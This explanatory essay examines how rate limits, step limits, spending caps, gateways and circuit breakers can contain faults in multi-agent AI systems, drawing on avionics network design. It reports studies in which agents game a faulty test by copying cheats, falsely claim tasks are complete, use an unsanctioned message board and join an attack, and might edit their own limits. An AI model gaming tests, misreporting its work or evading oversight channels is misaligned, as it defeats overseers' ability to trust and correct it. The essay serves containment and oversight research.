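A fixed limit doesn't react to a program that suddenly behaves differently but stays below the maximum. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore also restrict how fast usage may grow. Anthropic calls this a ramp limit:

ramp limit = highest recent use per minute + a fixed step

The result can't fall below a starting amount or rise above the ordinary rate limit. The starting amount and the step vary by model. If they are 100,000 and 50,000 tokens and the rate limit is 500,000, a program that always uses as much as it can gets 100,000 tokens in the first minute, 150,000 in the second and 500,000 in the ninth. As a rule of thumb, OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens per minute to increase their traffic by at most 50 percent every 15 minutes. At that pace, traffic takes about an hour and a half to grow from one million to ten million tokens per minute.

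A ramp limit slows a sudden fault and gives people time to notice it. It also slows a customer with a sudden legitimate need; designers of CAN guardians face the same problem with emergency bursts. It does little against a fault that develops gradually, because each successful minute raises the limit for the next.

Usage tiers work in a similar way over days and weeks. All three companies raise customers' limits automatically as they spend more or build up a history. At Google, a customer who has paid $100 and waited three days after the first payment moves to the second tier, where the monthly cap rises from $250 to $2,000 and the short-term spending limit from $10 to $200 per ten minutes. This makes commercial sense because paying customers are less likely to be fraudsters, but it weakens fault containment because a program that uses too much can qualify its owner for a larger allowance.

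### Spending caps

When a customer reaches Anthropic's monthly cap, all use stops until the first day of the next month, unless the customer obtains a higher limit. A cap protects the customer's money, but it also lets one faulty program stop all the others. Under Google's limits, a program that spends as fast as the ten-minute limit allows would exhaust the monthly cap in 250 minutes in the first tier and 100 minutes in the second. Every other program on the same billing account would then stop too.

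Customers can reduce this risk with smaller caps for individual projects. According to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, these work independently of the cap on the whole account. But PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the project caps take effect about ten minutes late and that customers pay for whatever they use in the meantime. It mentions a developer who had deleted all their API keys but whose charges still grew by $200 in 20 minutes. The cause was apparently a billing fault, not a runaway agent, but at that rate a cap that acts ten minutes late would let through $100 in extra charges.

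A spending limit on an Anthropic organization's default workspace may not count sessions of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents. The organization-wide limit does count them, but when it takes effect, it also stops the organization's other usage.

### Loops between agents, and step limits

Two agents that keep answering each other can use up a lot of money without sending many messages. Suppose they exchange six messages a minute, each 500 tokens long. The model keeps no memory between requests, so each request has to contain the whole conversation so far. After n messages, the two agents together use about

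6 × 500 × n = 3,000n input tokens per minute

The loop, which makes six requests per minute, reaches the Start tier's limit of 500,000 tokens per minute after 167 messages, or about 28 minutes. By then the model has read roughly 7 million tokens. The loop makes too few requests to reach the separate limit of 4,000 requests per minute.

Even the token limit may not stop the loop. Providers can store repeated text in a cache so that the model doesn't have to process it again, and Anthropic doesn't count text read from the cache toward the rate limit. Only the new messages would count, and they would use a few thousand tokens per minute. Anthropic still charges for cached text, at a reduced price, so the loop could continue until it reached a spending cap or the conversation became too long for the model.

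A step limit deals with this more directly. The program that runs the agent counts each model request and tool use, and ends the task when the count reaches a maximum. If each of the two agents may take 50 steps, the loop ends after 100 messages, or about 17 minutes. The model can't override the limit, because ordinary software does the counting. But if that software crashes and restarts the task from the beginning, the count also returns to zero.

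Step limits also fail if agents can start other agents. Suppose an agent may take 20 steps and can use each one to start another agent with 20 steps of its own. Three generations could then take

20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 steps

without any agent exceeding its limit. The agents need a common budget that each new one draws on. Anthropic's limit for Claude Managed Agents, 300 requests per minute to create agents, sessions and similar items, slows this kind of growth. It would still allow 18,000 such requests in an hour.

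### Retries and circuit breakers

A refused request can cause more traffic than a successful one, because programs usually try again. Suppose service A calls B, B calls C, and C calls D, and each makes up to three attempts. If D fails, C sends it three requests for every one from B, B sends C three for every one from A, and A makes three attempts of its own. D receives

3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests

for a single task, just when it is least able to handle them. OpenAI warns that nested retries multiply in this way and advises customers to limit both the number of attempts and the total time. It also recommends doubling or otherwise lengthening the wait after each failure. With waits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, a program makes six attempts in 31 seconds instead of hundreds. A small random delay keeps many programs from retrying at the same moment.

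A circuit breaker goes further and temporarily stops the calls. The calling program counts failures, and the breaker opens after, for example, five in a row. For the next 30 seconds, every call to that service fails immediately without using the network. The program then sends one test request. If it succeeds, normal traffic resumes; otherwise, the program waits another 30 seconds. In the chain above, a breaker in C would reduce its traffic to D to about two requests per minute until D recovered.

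Breakers of this kind protect a failing service from callers that work correctly. They offer little protection against a faulty caller, because the breaker is part of the caller's own software. They also respond only to failures, so two agents that successfully answer each other for hours never trip one, just as a CAN node that sends error-free frames never raises its own error counter.

### When the harm grows with the volume

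In May 2025, Anthropic began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, without the company's safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limit as preliminary and experimental, and as one of more than 100 new security controls.

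The limit works because weights are very large. At 1 Mbit/s, a terabyte takes

8 × 10¹² bits / 10⁶ bits per second = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days

If security staff checked the traffic once a week, they could discover the theft before 8 percent of the data had gone. Anthropic wants to set its limits low enough that even an attacker who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed. Its security systems can also block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft.

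The same limit does nothing against short messages. A 200-byte command has 1,600 bits and takes 1.6 milliseconds.

| Outbound limit | Time for one terabyte | Time for a 200-byte command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 1.6 ms |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 0.016 ms |
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 0.00016 ms |

In the 93 days it takes to send the terabyte, the line could carry five billion such commands. Delaying just one command by an hour would require a limit of less than half a bit per second, which would make the line useless for anything else.

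Anthropic gives no figures for its actual limits, but it can't hold all its outbound traffic to 1 Mbit/s, because that traffic includes its models' answers. Customers in the Scale tier may receive 2 million output tokens per minute from some models. At about four bytes per token, the text for one such customer comes to slightly more than 1 Mbit/s. The company therefore has to separate different kinds of traffic and set different limits for them. It reports that it had to find out how data leaves its internal systems to do this work. AFDX designers need to know the same about their own systems before they can declare any virtual link.

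The measures introduced in 2025 aim to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees without access to the weights, but not the most capable state attackers or insiders who have access. Anthropic says it may eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

### Permitted destinations and undeclared channels

For short commands, the useful control is a limit on where they can go. Operators can list the tools and internet addresses an agent may use and block everything else. If the program that runs the agent also enforces the list, an error in that program can disable the enforcement. A separate firewall avoids this, provided the agent can't change the firewall's settings. Some providers offer a similar control over models. OpenAI, for example, lets customers restrict which of its models a project can use.

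A request for a service that isn't on the list can also reveal a problem. In Drexler's example, a system that organizes food production can be expected to use services for preparing and delivering food, but a request to a service that can help synthesize nerve poisons should set off a warning. The list doesn't check whether a permitted request is sensible, so an agent that is allowed to send email can still send the wrong message, even if the address is correct.

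A list also doesn't cover channels that its writers don't know about. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with staff of METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from each other had used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them later joined an attack on another company. The agents had a common aim and could read each other's messages, which Drexler lists among the conditions that make collusion easier, though by his reasoning their large number should have made it harder.

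## Which parts of the avionics design carry over to AI services

Few authors have compared AI systems with aircraft networks, and those who have focus more on partitioning than on traffic limits. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that nobody knows exactly how a machine-learning component works, so engineers should treat it as an untrusted black box and check or guard it from outside while it runs. They want governments to encourage or require partitioning, diversity, external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms, particularly in high-risk uses. They also call it intractable to make the models themselves trustworthy. Many AI researchers would dispute that, but the case for outside checks doesn't depend on it, because aircraft makers put guardians even on nodes they had carefully built and tested.

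*Guardrails Are Not Enough*, in UX Magazine, makes the most explicit comparison. It likens separate connections between every pair of a company's software tools to the ARINC 429 wiring in older aircraft, and a shared platform for agents to the Boeing 787. It also calls the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, "the ARINC of the agent era". Its author heads a vendor in this market, which the article discloses. The parallel is only half right for networks, because ARINC's AFDX standard specifies both how computers send messages and which messages a switch must discard. By the article's own account, agents have no standard for deciding which actions may run.

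*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares agents with aviation's certification rules, which require flight-critical software to behave deterministically. An agent may answer the same request differently each time, so it can't meet that rule, but a device that only counts the agent's messages can. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) makes this division within a drone, running the unpredictable swarm software apart from the flight controls. A simple safety monitor has its own physical channel to both. If the swarm software crashes or misses a regular signal, the monitor commands the flight controls to enter a safe state.

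### Proposals for limits between agents

AI researchers have recognized the babbling idiot problem since at least *AIOS* (2024), which warned that one agent could dominate a shared model with excessive requests while the others waited. It proposed a kind of operating system to schedule the agents' access.

Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues have since made a much broader proposal in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They think very capable AI may first emerge from many limited agents working together, an idea they trace partly to Drexler. They want such agents to trade services inside a controlled market whose operators define, monitor and gate every channel to the outside. Each agent would register a role, which would determine the tools and data it may use. Firewalls would divide the market, so an agent that runs code could call an agent that holds data only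 through a slow, monitored gateway. A tiny tax on each interaction would discourage spam.

The market also has circuit breakers. If monitoring detects a sudden rise in messages between agents, for example, the operators' software can limit the rate of the fastest agents or, in the extreme, pause all non-essential activity. AFDX limits, by contrast, are always on. If an agent starts sending 1,000 messages a second and the monitor takes ten seconds to react, 10,000 messages go out. A permanent limit of ten per second would let through about 100 in that time. Tomašev and others had already argued in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) that guardrails must be in place beforehand, because AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant. By that reasoning, permanent limits should come before circuit breakers.

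*μACP* (2026) is closer to AFDX in form. It defines a fixed set of agents and channels, a bandwidth budget and a maximum message rate, and makes no assumptions about how an agent works inside. *Agent Contracts* (2026) instead limits the agents' total consumption to the system's budget, of which designers typically keep 10 to 15 percent in reserve. This eventually stops a looping agent, which could run forever under a rate limit alone. But agents that finish early return their unused budget to a common pool. If a looping agent may draw on the pool, it can use up what the others saved, much as a babbling virtual link can use up an account it shares with other links.

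### Five services and a gateway

The following design applies AFDX's rules to AI services. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published proposal.

An insurer uses five AI services to settle small claims. A coordinator assigns the work to four specialists: a document reader, a policy checker, a damage estimator and a payment service, which can pay up to $1,000 per request. Every message passes through a gateway, an ordinary program on a separate machine. None of the five services can change the gateway's table of permitted channels, and the gateway identifies each sender by a key that no other service has.

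Each specialist has one channel from the coordinator and one back to it. There are no channels between specialists, so if the estimator tries to order a payment directly, the gateway discards the message. The coordinator may send each specialist one request of up to 1,000 tokens every 20 seconds, except the payment service, which gets at most one a minute. The table shows the channels back to the coordinator and what happens when the estimator gets stuck and resends the same answer every second.

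| Sender of answers to the coordinator | Largest message (tokens) | Minimum interval | Sent per minute during the loop | Admitted per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | 4,000 | 20 s | 3 | 3 |
| Policy checker | 2,000 | 20 s | 3 | 3 |
| Damage estimator | 2,000 | 20 s | 60 | 3 |
| Payment service | 500 | 60 s | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the coordinator can read 30,000 tokens a minute, or 500 a second. The four channels can bring at most 24,500 a minute, which leaves a reserve of 18 percent. The longest delay follows from the formula for an AFDX port. In the worst case, all four specialists answer at the same moment:

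(4,000 + 2,000 + 2,000 + 500) / 500 = 17 seconds

This holds during the loop too, because the calculation includes the estimator's full allowance. Without the gateway, the estimator alone would send 120,000 tokens a minute, and the coordinator would fall 3.6 minutes behind for every minute of looping. After ten minutes, a new answer from the policy checker would wait over half an hour.

The loop also doesn't affect the coordinator's requests, which have their own channels. The document reader and the policy checker can still receive three requests a minute each, and the payment service can receive one. The insurer loses only the estimator. Any useful answers it still produces compete with the copies for three admissions a minute.

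The 17-second bound is less certain than an AFDX delay bound. An AFDX port always sends at line speed, but the insurer's rented model may slow down when other customers are busy. If the reading speed fell below 24,500 tokens a minute, the delay would have no bound. The channels would still be separate, but the insurer would need its own hardware or a provider that guarantees a minimum speed to promise a delivery time.

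### Declaring traffic when agents choose their own tools

Avionics designers can declare every flow because the programs on an aircraft don't change in flight. An AI agent decides during the task which tools to use and how often, but designers can still declare the channels it may use. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes IsolateGPT, a system that allows third-party components to interact only through defined interfaces with explicit permissions. Its overhead was below 30 percent for most of the queries its developers tested.

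Tools that change are harder to handle. *MAS-Guard* (2026) gives each agent a charter that describes its role and allows messages only in declared directions. In one set of security tests, messages could go from the user to the agent, from the agent to a tool, and back along the same route. But the tools' names didn't reliably indicate what the tools could do, so the researchers had to switch off the capability check, though they could still check each message's topic. Evidently, it is easier to declare which participants may exchange messages than what each one can do.

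Rates are also hard to declare, because an agent's use of a tool varies so much. If an agent normally makes two searches a minute but occasionally needs 40, the designers must either reserve 20 times the normal rate, leaving 95 percent of that capacity idle most of the time, or slow the agent down when it is busiest. Aircraft makers accept similarly low use, loading AFDX networks to about 10 percent, but idle network cable is far cheaper than idle AI hardware. For AI services, a limit below the peak is probably more practical, though it would delay some legitimate work.

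Somebody also has to own the table of channels. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations: one organization governs all the agents, several organizations agree on common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. They find that the available controls depend on the situation and move further out of the deploying organization's reach from the first to the third. The insurer can declare all its channels because it governs all five services. If the estimator belonged to a repair company, the two firms would have to agree on the limits and on who runs the gateway. On the open internet, the insurer could limit what its own agents send and accept, but nobody could add up all the flows, as AFDX designers do, to show that the shared capacity is sufficient.

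### Keeping the gateway independent

Rushby's conditions for a bus guardian carry over fairly directly to a gateway between AI services. The gateway should fail independently of the services it limits and have its own copy of the rules. It also needs its own clock, but the clock does not have to be synchronized with any other, because the gateway enforces intervals rather than a timetable.

Many current agents don't meet these conditions. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), the model, the program that runs it, its tools, its memory and its files often share one trust domain, with no protected boundary between them. A rate limit inside that domain gives weaker protection than the local guardian that shared a chip with its TTP/C controller. A random fault in the controller was unlikely to reprogram the guardian, but an agent that can edit files might change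 its own limit, perhaps just because the limit blocks its task.

The gateway also can't enforce its limits correctly if services share credentials. If the estimator had the coordinator's key, the gateway would treat the estimator's messages as the coordinator's and let the estimator order payments. An AFDX switch avoids this by tying each virtual link to one input port. Tomašev and colleagues propose an unforgeable cryptographic identity for every agent, which serves the same purpose as long as agents can't obtain each other's keys. The gateway can limit only traffic that passes through it. The OpenAI agents with the unsanctioned message board had another route, as did the device in the PCspooF attack on Time-Triggered Ethernet.

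*Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) goes further and proposes putting the enforcement into a separate programmable chip. The chip would read only a short label on each message, giving the sender, topic, time, expiry and priority, while software handled the content. It could hold back messages that come too early or too late, and block sensitive actions until a person approves them. This is very close to a bus guardian for AI agents, but so far it is only a concept. The paper presents no prototype and leaves open how the chip's guarantees would hold when agents join, leave or receive new objectives during a mission.

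A gateway that limits message rates only has to count messages, so it doesn't need to run any model, let alone the one the services use. Checking message content usually requires AI. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, but want AI-based checkers to differ from the systems they monitor and to be demonstrably more reliable.

### What a discarded message does

A single lost sensor reading hardly matters on an aircraft, but messages between AI services are more often one-off requests and results. The sender may try again if it gets no reply. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) lists acknowledgement and retransmission among the ways to make agent communication reliable.

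In the insurer's design, retries don't harm the other services because they are subject to the same channel's limit. The coordinator still receives three messages a minute from the estimator, however often the estimator retries. Like an AFDX switch, the gateway should deduct nothing from the channel's allowance for messages it refuses. Retries still cost money if the estimator calls a paid model for each one, and the gateway has to be fast enough to refuse them all.

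But the task may fail. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) deliberately dropped and corrupted messages between agents at several stages. At one stage, a flat arrangement of agents had a success rate about 67 percentage points higher than a chain or a hierarchy when a message was lost, and about 42 points higher when it was corrupted. At two other stages, the arrangement made almost no difference. Overall, changing to the flat arrangement made 19 to 27 percent of the failed cases succeed, while changing the model did so for at most 4.5 percent.

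The insurer's coordinator and specialists form a hierarchy, so a lost message could be harmful. If the gateway discards a message to or from the estimator, the coordinator might wait indefinitely or continue without an estimate. The gateway could reduce the harm by notifying both ends of what it has discarded. The coordinator could then treat the estimator as failed and send the claim to a human.

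### Harm in permitted messages

None of these limits checks whether a message is correct. Rushby's *Composition of Critical Properties* warns that engineers must worry about the unintended consequences of intended channels as well as unintended interactions. For example, in *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 test of agents with real tools, several agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI Desperately Needs Guardrails* lists other problems from the same test, including uncontrolled use of resources, denial of service and unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another. Rate limits help with the first two, but unsafe practices can spread through a few ordinary messages.

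*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents worked on a problem over several rounds. Many of the failures emerged only after the agents had seen each other's answers. The agents agreed too early or dropped a correct answer that only a minority had given.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether a fault can spread when one agent sees another's work, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example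 by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then formed teams that shared a file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

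A gateway would have passed every entry in that record, because each came from a legitimate sender, had a normal size and arrived at the right time. A wrong altitude on an AFDX network can pass for the same reasons. But a display that receives a wrong altitude doesn't produce more of them, whereas the agents copied the fault and put it back into the record for others to see.

Labelling a cheat "rejected" didn't reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer that ran the same model as the workers approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so sharing a model didn't prevent the reviewer from catching this fault. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, nearly always with the "rejected" label, also cheated. Removing rejected work before other agents see it might work better, but Vaid leaves that for future research.

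Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and nothing carried the label "accepted". One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with labels, where Vaid changed only one feature of the record, because agents with cheating neighbours may have differed from the others in other ways, such as how much failing code they had seen. All the tasks were also programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

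### Do copies of one model fail separately?

Aircraft reliability calculations assume that units fail independently, but copies of a program share its errors, and AI services are often copies of the same program. Tomašev and colleagues mention that agents may be instances of a single model and count this as an advantage because it makes coordination easier, but it is a serious disadvantage for fault containment.

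Suppose three copies of the model that Vaid used most, GPT-5.6 Luna, work on the same problem, and the system accepts the majority result. If each copy cheated independently 7 percent of the time, two or more would cheat in about 1.4 percent of cases. But in one experiment, 96 percent of these agents cheated when the record contained a single accepted cheat. If all three copies see such a record, a majority would cheat in more than 99 percent of cases, so the third copy adds almost no protection.

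Models differ in how readily they copy a cheat. When agents running GPT-5.6 Terra could see one accepted cheat, 58 percent of them cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its cases. A team of one Luna, one Terra and one Opus 5.5 agent would rarely cheat unanimously, but Luna and Terra would still form a cheating majority about 56 percent of the time. A mixed team therefore needs a rule that lets one dissenting agent stop the work. It is also hard to predict which model will resist. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

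The networks also show copies failing in parallel. Each network contained 191 agents that Vaid had not planted. When no honest agent posted a warning, 11 percent of them, or about 21 per network, cheated in the first round after the planted cheat. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so some 15 agents per network must have started without seeing its code. Vaid confirms that some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and a further experiment suggests why. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14 percent cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. The messages they saw were entirely correct but still triggered the same weakness in several copies at once.

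### Time to respond

The best reply to these objections is that limits on rate and channels bound how fast and how far a fault can spread, whatever the messages contain, which leaves time to respond. Suppose the coordinator in the insurer's design wrongly orders one payment after another. If staff need ten minutes to notice and stop it, the insurer makes at most 11 payments, one at the start and one after each minute, and loses at most $11,000. Without the gateway, a coordinator that sent one order a second could trigger 600 payments in that time and cost the insurer $600,000.

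Vaid's experiments support the reply only indirectly, because none of them varied the rate of messages, but they show that an early response works much better than a late one. In teams with one cheater and no accepted work, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and 2 did after two warnings. Once the cheat had been accepted into the record, 82 percent still cheated after a warning. Vaid recommends that warnings reach the team before work is accepted, and a delay between submission and acceptance would give them time to arrive.

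There is also some evidence that narrower channels help. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation in 70 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent for agents without that experience. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate fell to 39 percent. The effect here depended on how much of the earlier conversation the new agent received, which a limit on size or content can control but a limit on frequency can't.

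*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) shows how a system could use the time. Airlock records which agents have used each other's output. After an alert, it isolates the agents and pending actions that depend on the faulty output and lets the rest continue. In its main tests, and in a smart home with real devices, it blocked every faulty action that came after the alert. It relies on someone or something else to raise the alert, and until then only the permanent limits restrict the damage.

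Alerts often lead to no effective response. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 95 failures of multi-agent systems. In a third of them, the fault came to light during the run, but no response removed its effects. The sample leaves out any runs that a timely response rescued, so it can't show how often responses work. It does suggest that extra time helps little unless someone outside the group of agents has the authority and means to intervene.

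The insurer could give that authority to an employee who approves each payment. At one request a minute, a person can read the claim before deciding. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents could overwhelm human reviewers with the volume of requests. The gateway prevents this as long as the coordinator has no other route to the payment service.
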